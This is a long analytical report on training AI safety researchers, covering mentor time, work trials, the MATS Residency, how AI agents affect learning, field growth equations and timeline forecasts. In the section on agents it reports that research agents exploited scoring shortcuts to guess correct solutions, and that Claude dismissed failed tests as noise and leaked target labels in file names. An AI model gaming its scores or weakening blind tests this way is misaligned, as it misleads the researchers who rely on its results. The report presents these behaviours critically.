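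Nanda's choices differ from the results of the central screen. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found 23 of his trainees among the summer 2026 applicants. Mentors ranked eight of the 14 who failed the screen and five of the nine who passed, so the two groups were ranked at about the same rate. The sample is tiny, and Nanda may have done some of the ranking himself, in which case the result partly shows that he agreed with his own earlier judgment.

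Applicants have to do a lot of work for the trial, most of them don't get a place, and someone has to read what they write. But they do learn something from it. In summer 2025, five people who didn't get past Nanda's online phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped 8 to 10 others turn their sprint projects into papers.

There may also be a limit to how much selection can improve. Average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, although MATS moved partway to central review in the last of them. MATS takes this to mean that the pool of applicants matters more than the scoring method. But mentors may instead judge fellows against other fellows they know, in which case the average would stay at about 7 even if every cohort were better than the one before.

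### Short trials and standard references

In late 2025, some employers told MATS that they would like four-week work trials purely for hiring. These trials would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. If total mentor time stayed the same, each candidate could get only 8 to 10 hours of it, compared with the 40 a fellow gets now. Mentors would spend most of those hours watching the candidate work and would have little time left to teach.

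Employers also asked for the opposite, since they often find even three months too short to judge whether someone can work independently.

The two requests are easier to reconcile if employers use them for different decisions. A month is probably enough to learn whether someone writes usable code, takes criticism and gets on with a particular team. Independence takes longer to judge, because the supervisor has to stop helping and see how the person does alone. But this needn't take much mentor time. A program could run short trials first, then give the most promising people a long extension with a meeting every few weeks. Nanda's trainees already go through similar stages: a 12-hour task, five weeks, 12 weeks, and then an optional extension of 3 to 12 months.

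Short trials would put much of the burden on candidates. Someone with a job would have to take a month off for what amounts to a long interview, and might finish without a paper or much training. Paying participants would help, but it wouldn't reduce the risk to their current job.

Employers also suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A standard form could save mentors from answering the same questions for every employer, and could help fellows whose mentors are less well connected.

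MATS's own ratings suggest that such a form would contain less information than it appears to. When mentors scored fellows on four qualities, a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. Mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. A form with separate boxes for taste and independence could have the same problem, leaving an employer unsure whether the fellow can work alone.

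Mentors may also lack a basis for comparison, since many see only one or two fellows at a time and can't say whether someone is in the top tenth. Research managers see more fellows and could help set a common standard. Specific questions would also help, such as whether the fellow chose the last experiment without being told to. But if jobs depended on the form, mentors would have the same reason as professors to exaggerate their praise.

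Evidence on existing references is weak. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 86 fellows in one cohort, those with a referee from an AI safety organization received an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. That fits employers' low opinion of academic references, but the differences are small. Knowing that a fellow had a safety referee also didn't improve predictions based on the central reviewers' scores. The analysis didn't consider what the referees wrote, so a detailed reference might still be more useful.

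### Milestone reviews and the MATS Residency

Experienced researchers may not need weekly meetings with a mentor. The Residency, which MATS announced in August 2026, will support up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months each. One track is for experienced people moving in from fields such as machine learning, one offers two-year staff posts to researchers who want to develop their own agenda, and one is for founders of new agendas or organizations.

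Residents work in blocks. At the end of each block, they submit their work, their evidence and their aims for the next one. A panel of MATS staff and outside advisors reviews these and decides what support the project needs. MATS says advisors contribute mainly at admission and these reviews, and do not supervise residents day to day.

If an advisor spent three hours on each of four reviews a year, a resident would use 12 hours of senior time, compared with 45 for weekly one-hour meetings. Across 30 residents, this would save 990 hours, enough to mentor about 25 fellows at 40 hours each. That would be a useful but small gain for a program that takes about 300 fellows a year.

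The Residency has no results yet. Applications closed on October 31, 2026, MATS plans to make final offers in late December, and the first residents will start in early 2027. Since some will stay for two years, a full assessment won't be possible before 2029.

An earlier kind of review has had discouraging results. MATS has reviewers grade research plans written by its fellows. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings was 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 the following winter. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows published. Residents will submit completed work as well as plans, and completed work should be easier to judge. But the panel will need to do considerably better than the plan graders if its decisions are to replace a mentor's.

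Infrequent reviews also let mistakes last longer. A mentor who meets someone weekly may notice a broken experiment within days, while a panel that meets every three months might not see it until the block ends. Residents are less likely to make basic errors, and each may get a peer to hold them accountable, but a machine learning professor new to alignment could still spend a whole block on a question that alignment researchers consider settled.

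The Residency is also expensive. It pays $155,000 to $285,000, while MATS gives winter 2027 fellows a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks, equivalent to about $83,000 a year, plus housing and food. A donor would pay more per person to save senior researchers' time, which makes sense for people who can already do research but would be a poor way to train beginners. MATS says the track for career changers is not designed for people new to research.

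### New mentors and new organizations

MATS also looks for new mentors. Although 87 people volunteered for winter 2024–25, MATS brought in fewer extra mentors and fellows than it had hoped, and accepted only 77 fellows.

The volunteers may also work on different topics from the fellows who need mentors, and an extra interpretability mentor is little use to a fellow who wants to study control. Of that winter's applicants, 24 worked on interpretability, 18 on oversight and control, and 14 on evaluations.

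MATS now recruits mentors more actively. In September 2026, it advertised a job headhunting them three or four times a year and judging returning mentors by their engagement, their past fellows' ratings of them, and those fellows' careers. Dropping mentors who rarely turn up would improve the training without anyone giving more hours.

Recruiting a mentor doesn't always add to the field's capacity. Some mentors in the winter 2023–24 program said they would otherwise have mentored somewhere else, and 74% of those who answered said mentoring took time from their existing projects. The field gains most from recruiting people who have time to mentor but no trainees, such as researchers whose employers won't let them hire.

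New organizations can employ such people. A job at a small research group can give a beginner years of supervision, compared with a few months in a fellowship. MATS alumni have founded several organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. MATS now has a founders' track in its fellowship as well as the one in the Residency.

Few fellows become founders soon after a program. Mentors in winter 2023–24 judged that 16% of the fellows they evaluated could start a new AI safety research organization within a year. In its follow-up of the 2024 extension, MATS identified one fellow who had done so, as a co-founder of Decode Research. The mentors had been asked who could start an organization, and many people with that ability would rather do research.

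A new organization may reduce mentor capacity at first, because the founder has to spend time raising money, finding an office and hiring staff instead of supervising. Suppose a founder who used to supervise two people supervises no one during a year of setting up, and then supervises five. The field loses two training places for that year and has three more than before afterwards, so the gain makes up for the loss twenty months after the founder starts. This assumes that someone keeps funding the organization and that the extra places go to people who need training. If the founder hires only researchers who already work independently, as many employers prefer to, the new organization will produce more research but train hardly anyone.

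## How AI research tools change training and supervision

A founder who can't find independent researchers can now use AI agents instead of training beginners, because agents can do much of the work that beginners used to do. Given a well-defined problem, an agent can suggest an idea, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to choose the next experiment. Agents also help trainees produce research sooner, but they change what trainees learn and how much their mentors have to check.

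### What agents can do

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. On the scoring scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

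Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, slightly less than the 12-week stipend MATS pays one winter 2027 fellow.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since the people were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. One of the agents' better methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production-scale Claude model. The agents also exploited shortcuts: on a set of coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and used that to guess which were correct.

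The agents could progress so quickly because a computer scored every attempt. Wen and colleagues point out that a computer can't score most alignment research this way, and they expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the experiment probably understates what agents can do now.

### Reaching a first output sooner

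In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Kane (2026) describes arriving at MATS in January 2026 with no formal research experience and never having used a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI experiments. Claude wrote all the code. Kane and a teammate submitted a paper to NeurIPS after the main program, even though their team had spent about five of the 12 weeks looking for a project.

This is one person's account, and measurements of how much time agents save fellows are hard to find. The MATS publication tracker doesn't yet allow a fair comparison, because it has no figure for an earlier cohort at the same stage as Kane's. One will be possible in May 2027, when the summer 2026 fellows will be eleven months in, since the tracker shows that 59% of the summer 2025 fellows had published eleven months after starting.

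A rough calculation suggests that agents save a limited amount of time. The typical MATS fellow publishes about 14 months after applying, and about ten of those months come after the first day of the program. If coding took up 40% of those ten months and agents cut coding time by three quarters, the fellow would save three months. Fellows in 2025 already used AI to write code, so the further saving is probably smaller. Agents also don't shorten the 19 weeks between the application deadline and the first day.

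Once agents write the code, fellows can run more experiments, and computing power starts to limit them. Kane realized that 32 GPUs for half an hour cost the same as two GPUs for eight hours, and got results much faster after switching. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week for that cohort and doubled it for the next. Some fellows doing reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, spent over $40,000 in three months. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 of computing a month. A donor can therefore slightly shorten the delay to first output by paying for more computing, which takes no mentor time.

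### Learning less from the work

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) points out that students have traditionally built their understanding of computing by writing code. If an AI agent writes the code for them, they may finish a task without learning much.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Shen worked on as an Anthropic fellow. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as possible. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

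The programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). A difference that large (0.74 standard deviations) would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily have been chance. Scores differed most on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

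Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
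| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able participants may simply have asked better questions. Still, the last group had the assistant write the code and got the highest scores, so using it that way did not rule out learning.

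The trial measured only what people knew about one library right after using it, so it can't show whether AI users would catch up over a few months or how AI affects research taste. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

A later study found a similar problem with agents. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others wrote most of the code themselves, using a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines. The agent users built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features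 without an agent, the agent users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. They did worse than chatbot users whose first version was equally good.

Neither study exactly replicates the other, because Balepur and colleagues tested whether students understood the code they had just submitted, while Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers had learned something new. Both studies used older models than trainees use now. A better model makes fewer errors, so trainees get fewer chances to practice finding them.

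Among the agent users, weak programmers built games as good as those of strong programmers, and only their answers to questions about the code distinguished the two groups. If the same is true of research, a fellow's first paper is now even weaker evidence of the fellow's skill than it used to be, and mentors and employers will have to ask people to explain their experiments.

Trainees still need to understand code they don't write. Kane found Claude fast and useful but unscientific. When a model passed two of four tests, Claude attributed the failures to noise. Kane also asked Claude to have other AI agents judge a dataset without knowing which behavior it was supposed to show, but Claude often named the behavior in the file name. A trainee has to recognize that this ruins the test, and may fail to if they have always let an agent design their experiments.

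But agents could also help trainees develop research taste faster. If agents cut the time to test an idea from three months to three weeks, a trainee would get feedback 17 times a year instead of four. Kane's team presented results to its mentors every Thursday, and sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded. So trainees may now learn less about code, which is the only effect the two studies measured, and more about which experiments are worth running.

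### What employers want from juniors

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 noticed a similar weakness. Senior engineers recognized badly designed AI code and told the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted and built on it until someone had to rewrite everything. Balepur and colleagues likewise found that students who automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand their code less well.

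Studies of how fast developers work with AI seem to contradict the employers. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a research review, describes trials at three firms in which 4,867 developers finished about 26% more tasks with AI, and novices gained the most. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers working on mature software took about 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had sped them up.

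These trials tested older tools and mostly measured how fast people finished a task. An employer also has to maintain the code afterwards, and a junior can gain more speed than a senior but still leave more work for colleagues. The speed may be worth that extra work in a fellowship, where a project may last only three months, but this is less likely for software that a safety team will use for years.

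Agents seem to have made research easier to produce but research jobs harder to get. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that AI would lower the minimum technical skill needed to contribute, and that some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews. He advised MATS applicants to be able to code without it, at least for now. If everyone can get an agent to run an experiment, running one no longer makes a candidate stand out. In a reply to a reader, MATS wrote that AI companies still want iterators but expect AI to take over most of what they do within a few years. The companies are therefore looking for iterators with exceptional research taste.

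Comprehensive data on junior alignment hiring in 2026 are hard to find, but the available figures show no collapse. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows have joined the company, and it is still recruiting new fellows. MATS added an autumn cohort this year. Kane estimates that 10% to 15% of the winter fellows got job offers during the program or shortly after.

None of these figures separates jobs running experiments from jobs choosing which experiments to run, and more places on training programs don't necessarily mean more jobs afterwards. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to drop between late 2027 and late 2030, so it is too early to tell whether they were right.

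### More results to check

Kane tried running four serious experiments at once, each with its own Claude. All four had critical logical flaws because Kane could not keep track of them well enough to supervise the agents. Kane then settled on running two at a time.

The same problem could arise across science. If agents speed up the early stages of research more than testing and checking, untested ideas and unchecked results will pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

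The effect on mentors' time depends on how much of the extra work they check. The earlier estimate of 40 hours per trainee included 12 hours for messages and reading results and eight for editing a paper. Suppose agents let each trainee produce twice as many results and write two papers instead of one. If the mentor checks everything as carefully as before, each trainee needs 60 hours. The 10,000 hours in the earlier example then cover 167 trainees instead of 250, but those trainees write 333 papers instead of 250.

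Few mentors are likely to add 20 hours per trainee. Kane's weekly meeting lasted just under an hour however many experiments there were to discuss. When the number of results doubles and the meeting stays the same length, the mentor sees a smaller share of the results and the trainee has to check the rest. Trainees can share some of this checking by reviewing each other's experiments, but they may all miss the same kinds of mistakes.

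### AI as a mentor

Models can explain papers, criticize research plans and comment on drafts at any hour. Kane describes mentors as unavailable by default, apart from a weekly meeting and occasional free moments to answer questions on Slack. Without a model, a trainee who gets stuck on a Friday might have to wait until Monday for help.

The trial by Shen and Tamkin gives a rough idea of how well models explain things. The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored 65%, about the same as the 67% average for people without AI. The 12 people in the three higher-scoring groups averaged 69%. Using the assistant sensibly avoided the harm but brought little or no benefit. A newer model might teach better, and a research paper is harder to understand alone than a library with good documentation.

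Models can also find errors in finished work. Early users of Claude Science, Anthropic's toolkit for scientists, asked for a button that would check its output skeptically. According to The Scientist's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, such checks noticeably improved accuracy, but researchers still had to check the results carefully.

Models are less reliable at judging research plans. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning submissions to a major machine learning conference into 1,099 research proposals and using the original reviewers' scores to mark which were sound. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as models rating unsound ideas as sound. A beginner who asks a model to assess a flawed plan may therefore get encouragement instead of a warning.

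The best evidence on research taste in alignment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026). Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

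On these figures, one experienced researcher's opinion is about as informative as seven or eight independent opinions from the model. Asking the same model eight times would not be equivalent, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. But the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and if its true rate were 70%, two independent opinions would be enough to match the researcher's.

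Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Trainees often have to choose between approaches to the same question, because a mentor may assign the question and leave them to decide how to tackle it.

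Human judgment is also less reliable than the 77% suggests. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and with uncertain cases included. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and with uncertain cases removed, and it rose further when only large differences in score were kept. A mentor's quick reaction to a plan may therefore be much less useful than half an hour of discussion.

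Zhong and colleagues tested whether models could come up with ideas like those researchers go on to pursue. They gave models the papers published in four areas of computing through 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. The models often found the right problems but rarely the concrete approaches. This is weak evidence about the best models, because several of those tested were small and cheap, and the test penalized good ideas that nobody had pursued. But when experts compared the proposals with real papers, without knowing which was which, the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in their chances of success, so they could easily mislead a beginner.

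Models may be able to learn research taste from the right data. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked eleven leading models to sort management research pitches into four levels of quality. The models averaged 31% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models that the researchers trained on journals' publication decisions did better. Alignment has far fewer such decisions to learn from, and nobody yet knows which of its recent papers will matter.

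For now, a program could reasonably let models do half of the mentor's editing and a quarter of the messages and reading, while people still choose the projects. That would save seven of the 40 hours, or about a third of the 20 extra hours needed to check twice as much work.

### Is it still worth training people?

Some people could reasonably conclude from this that the field should train fewer newcomers. The software engineer in the first section needed 18 to 24 months to reach independent work. Someone like her who decides to enter the field today would get there in the second half of 2028, when employers may already want fewer junior staff. Until then, she would mostly do work that agents are getting better at. Her mentor could instead spend the same 40 hours directing agents, which don't need housing or a visa and cost Wen and colleagues about $22 an hour to run.

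Kidd says that most of the alignment field's money and staff support a plan to build AI that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. If the plan works, AI will take over a large part of what today's trainees are learning to do.

But the same experiments show how much agents still depend on people. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and they made much faster progress when each started with a different direction. People also built the test, removed shortcuts from the data, caught the agents exploiting other shortcuts and discovered that a promising method didn't work on a larger model. Wen and colleagues want agents to take over well-specified problems so that researchers can spend more time on vague, risky ones. People's intuitions about those problems can be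 wrong too, since the agents succeeded with several methods that the researchers had expected to fail.

Agents also make each capable researcher more productive. If they tripled a researcher's output, she would produce as much in two years as she would in six without them. Training her could then be worthwhile even if AI replaced her fairly soon. The gain depends on whether she can tell good results from bad ones, because agents can also triple the output of someone with poor judgment.

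Anthropic's behavior fits this second view. It is training people while automating alignment research, and both the automated researcher and TASTE came partly out of its fellowship. This is only weak evidence that training will be worthwhile in the long run. The fellows produce useful research within four months, and the program helps Anthropic find staff, so running it would make sense even if the company expected to need few junior researchers by 2029.

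The two sides mostly disagree about whether AI will develop good research taste before today's trainees do. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with experienced researchers. If that takes one year, most people who start training now will be too late to do much that AI can't. If it takes five, the field will badly need people who can direct agents, and it will have to start training them before it knows which forecast is right.

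The case for training people only to run experiments has weakened. Programs still need that stage, because people also learn to choose experiments by running them. Programs can make sure fellows learn from it, for example by having them predict results, debug some code without help and explain to their mentor why a test was fair. They can also favor applicants who already have good judgment from another field. A machine learning professor moving into alignment may need only 9 to 18 months to work independently, and AI agents can now write the code she no longer has time to write.

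## Growth limits and what a trainee adds before a deadline

A field that trains people by apprenticeship needs some of its trainees to become mentors. That takes years, so an hour of mentoring that would be worthwhile over a decade may be wasted if powerful AI arrives next year. Simple formulas can roughly estimate how fast the number of mentors can grow and how long it takes a trainee's work to make up for the mentor's time.

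### When mentors produce mentors

Suppose each mentor starts k trainees a year, and a share r of those trainees become mentors themselves after L years. Each year, a share δ of mentors leave. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate g, then:

g + δ = k × r × e^(−gL)

The left side is the number of new mentors the field needs each year, per existing mentor, to replace those who leave and grow at rate g. The right side is the number it gets. People who become mentors this year started training L years ago, when the field was smaller. The factor e^(−gL) is the size of the field then as a fraction of its size today.

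Suppose each mentor takes on two trainees a year (k = 2), a quarter of them become mentors (r = 0.25) after four years (L = 4), and 5% of mentors leave each year (δ = 0.05). Then g is about 0.19, which compounds to 21% a year. If there are 100 mentors today, there were about 47 four years ago, and they took on roughly 95 trainees a year. At the current rate, about 24 of those trainees become mentors each year and five mentors leave, for a net gain of 19 a year.

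These inputs are illustrative. Four years is within the earlier estimate that a MATS fellow needs two and a half to five years before they can supervise. MATS places about 120 fellows with 100 mentors in each cohort, so a mentor who takes part in two cohorts a year takes on slightly more than two trainees a year on average. The share of trainees who become mentors is closer to a guess, because no program seems to publish it.

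| Change to the example | g | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 21% |
| Training takes half as long (L = 2) | 0.25 | 29% |
| Each mentor starts twice as many trainees (k = 4) | 0.28 | 32% |
| Twice the share become mentors (r = 0.5) | 0.28 | 32% |
| No mentor ever leaves (δ = 0) | 0.21 | 24% |
| 10 mentors per 100 arrive from other fields each year | 0.24 | 27% |

Doubling the share of trainees who become mentors has the same effect as doubling the number of trainees, but mentors don't have to take on anyone extra. Doubling the number of trainees would also leave less attention for each, which may reduce the share who become mentors. If that share fell by 35%, about the difference between big and small research groups in other sciences, growth would reach 25% instead of 32%. A field that trained everyone through US PhDs, with L at seven and a half years and the rest unchanged,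 would grow by 14% a year.

The table gives long-run rates, which take years to appear. If every mentor took on twice as many trainees starting tomorrow, the first extra mentors would be ready in late 2030.

Mentors from other fields start helping much sooner. In the table, their number grows along with the field. If a fixed 20 people moved over each year instead, they would add 20 percentage points to growth in a field of 100 mentors but only two points in a field of 1,000, and the growth rate would fall back toward 21% over time.

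Kidd wants much faster growth, and in *AI safety undervalues founders* he discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Tenfold growth requires the field to grow 33% a year, which in the example means just over four trainees per mentor per year. Hundredfold growth requires 78% a year, or 25 trainees per mentor. No mentor could properly train 25 beginners a year, so growth that fast would have to come mostly from experienced people moving from other fields, or from much shorter training.

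### How fast the field is growing

In a post he describes as largely "hot takes", Kidd estimates that the number of people doing AI safety research grows by about 25% a year. This is close to the growth in full-time technical AI safety staff, who roughly doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% a year.

This is close to the 21% in the example, but the match is weak evidence for the equation. The equation would give 25% if a third of trainees became mentors instead of a quarter, and nobody knows the true share well enough to rule out either fraction.

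The headcounts may also be too low, because they cover known safety organizations and miss many university researchers. They total about 1,100 people in 2025 for the whole field, including policy. But according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot's courses alone have nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles. Either the field has grown a lot since the 2025 count, or the count missed many people.

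No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist, but research output is still rising quickly. A language model classified accepted papers at three big machine learning conferences by title and abstract, and counted 744 on AI safety in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder, so researchers who never trained under the field's own mentors probably account for much of the growth.

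Interest in training is growing faster than the headcount. Kidd reports that applications for MATS fellowships grow by 80% a year, and applications to mentor by 120%. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows slower growth. Completed applications rose from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 1,454 in summer 2025 (up 23%) and 2,210 in summer 2026 (up 52%). They rose by 48% between the two most recent winters in the data. Some of the jump in 2026 may reflect better advertising, since MATS sponsored The Cognitive Revolution to promote that summer's program.

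### Why research jobs grow more slowly than applications

A shortage of mentors, weaker applicants or a high hiring bar could each explain why applications grow so much faster than the field.

A shortage of volunteer mentors probably isn't limiting growth. MATS took on only about half of the people who applied to mentor in summer 2025, and mentor applications are growing faster than fellow applications.

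The evidence that applicants are getting weaker is inconsistent. MATS concludes that its applicant pool is slowly becoming less credentialed and that the share with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its own table shows that share falling from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in summer 2026. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, then dropped to 8% in summer 2026. But the categories for that summer add up to only 75%, compared with at least 98% in earlier cohorts, so the drop probably reflects missing data or a changed question. Mentors' ratings of admitted fellows have stayed level.

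Of the possible limits on growth, the hiring bar fits the evidence best. Constellation and Kairos, which supports university groups, estimate that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. If the field loses 5% of its people a year and grows by 25%, it takes in about 330 newcomers a year if it has 1,100 people now, or about 900 if it has 3,000. Even though some fellows do two programs and others already have jobs, programs train many more people than the field seems to absorb.

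Employers also report a shortage of qualified candidates. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and a clear need but say candidates don't meet their bar. 80,000 Hours writes that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers.

Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, told Business Insider that she can raise the money to make METR many times larger but can't find the people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says METR has 35 people and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. A salary that high should attract almost anyone qualified, so METR probably lacks people who can already do the job rather than people willing to learn it.

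Employers set a high hiring bar largely because they can't spare people to supervise new hires, so the bar partly reflects a mentor shortage at a later stage. In the growth equation, a high bar lowers r, the share of trainees who become mentors, but doesn't change k. Adding fellowship places would do little for growth unless more fellows also got jobs where they could keep learning.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues instead that money sits unused because too few people can judge funding proposals. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. The post was written to recruit grantmakers, and METR's experience suggests that established groups can get funding. But a shortage of grantmakers could well hold back new organizations, some of which would hire recent fellows.

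Delay may also explain part of the gap. Someone who applied to MATS in 2026 could not appear in a 2025 headcount. If counts in 2027 and 2028 still show growth of 25%, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

The fastest-growing teams are a poor guide to how fast the whole field can grow. Kidd says the nonprofit FAR.AI doubles in size every year, as MATS has throughout its history. But a field of 600 people that grows by 25% in a year gains only 150, and a single team that tripled from 40 people would need 80 of them.

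### When a trainee repays the mentor

Growth rates matter less if human research will soon stop affecting the outcome. The deadline is the date when that happens. A mentor who spends time on a trainee gives up some research now in exchange for the trainee's research later, which is worthwhile only if the trainee does enough of it before the deadline.

Suppose the trainee costs c years of the mentor's time and reaches independent work after L′ years. With probability r′ the trainee stays in the field, and from then on produces a fraction q of what the mentor would. The mentor's time pays off only if:

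time until the deadline > L′ + c ÷ (r′ × q)

A c of 0.06 is about 110 hours of an 1,800-hour working year, which is well above the earlier estimate of 40 hours for a 12-week project and leaves room for an extension. If L′ is one year from the first day of training, r′ is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the average trainee produces 0.24 mentor-years of research per year after training and takes three months to make up the 0.06. The deadline therefore has to be at least 1.25 years away.

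Most of the 15 months to the break-even point is the training year. Either halving the trainee's output or doubling the mentor's time delays that point by only three months, to a year and a half. Donors should count from the application deadline, which adds the 19-week wait at MATS.

The formula ignores anything the trainee produces during training. If a fellow works at a tenth of the mentor's rate from the start, the fellow's work makes up for the mentor's time in about seven months. In practice, research output doesn't arrive at a steady rate. The typical MATS fellow takes around ten months from the first day to a publication, so a deadline in month nine could leave only a half-finished draft.

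The table below shows how many mentor-years each type of trainee adds by the deadline, after subtracting the supervision they have had by then. It assumes that a PhD student becomes independent after five years and gets 45 hours of supervision a year. Students with some output start producing in their second year, at a tenth of the mentor's rate. The machine learning professor works at 60% of the mentor's rate after a year and 18 hours of a mentor's time. The table also assumes that every trainee has an 80% chance of staying.

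| Trainee | Time to repay the mentor | Deadline in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow, no output during training | 1.25 years | −0.06 | 0.42 | 2.10 |
| Fellow, some output during training | 0.6 years | 0.04 | 0.52 | 2.20 |
| PhD student, no output during training | 5.5 years | −0.03 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| PhD student, some output during training | 1.3 years | −0.03 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
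| Machine learning professor | 1 year | −0.01 | 0.95 | 4.31 |

With a one-year deadline, the choice of trainee hardly matters because the gains and losses are all small. With three years, the professor adds about twice as much as a fellow, and a PhD student is worthwhile only for the papers written during training. With ten years, every route produces a net gain, even though the table omits the people these trainees would go on to train.

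A trainee can also repay the mentor's time without being the best use of it. The mentor could have taken a better trainee or spent the hours directing AI agents. More importantly, the trainee might have entered the field anyway. If mentoring only brings someone in six months sooner, it adds half a year of their output, or 0.12 mentor-years, and uses 0.06 mentor-years of the mentor's time. If it brings them in three months sooner, the added output only equals the mentor's time, however distant the deadline.

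### What current forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, now expects key milestones well before 2033, the central estimate MATS was using in January. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose access to it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

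A METR report was the biggest reason for the change. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4%. They then extrapolated with several methods, most of which gave an arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

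These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was 2035. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Brendan Halstead still saw a 20% chance that this milestone would come after January 2035. Progress has sped up, but forecasts that change this much in a year could change again, so a program shouldn't plan for a single date.

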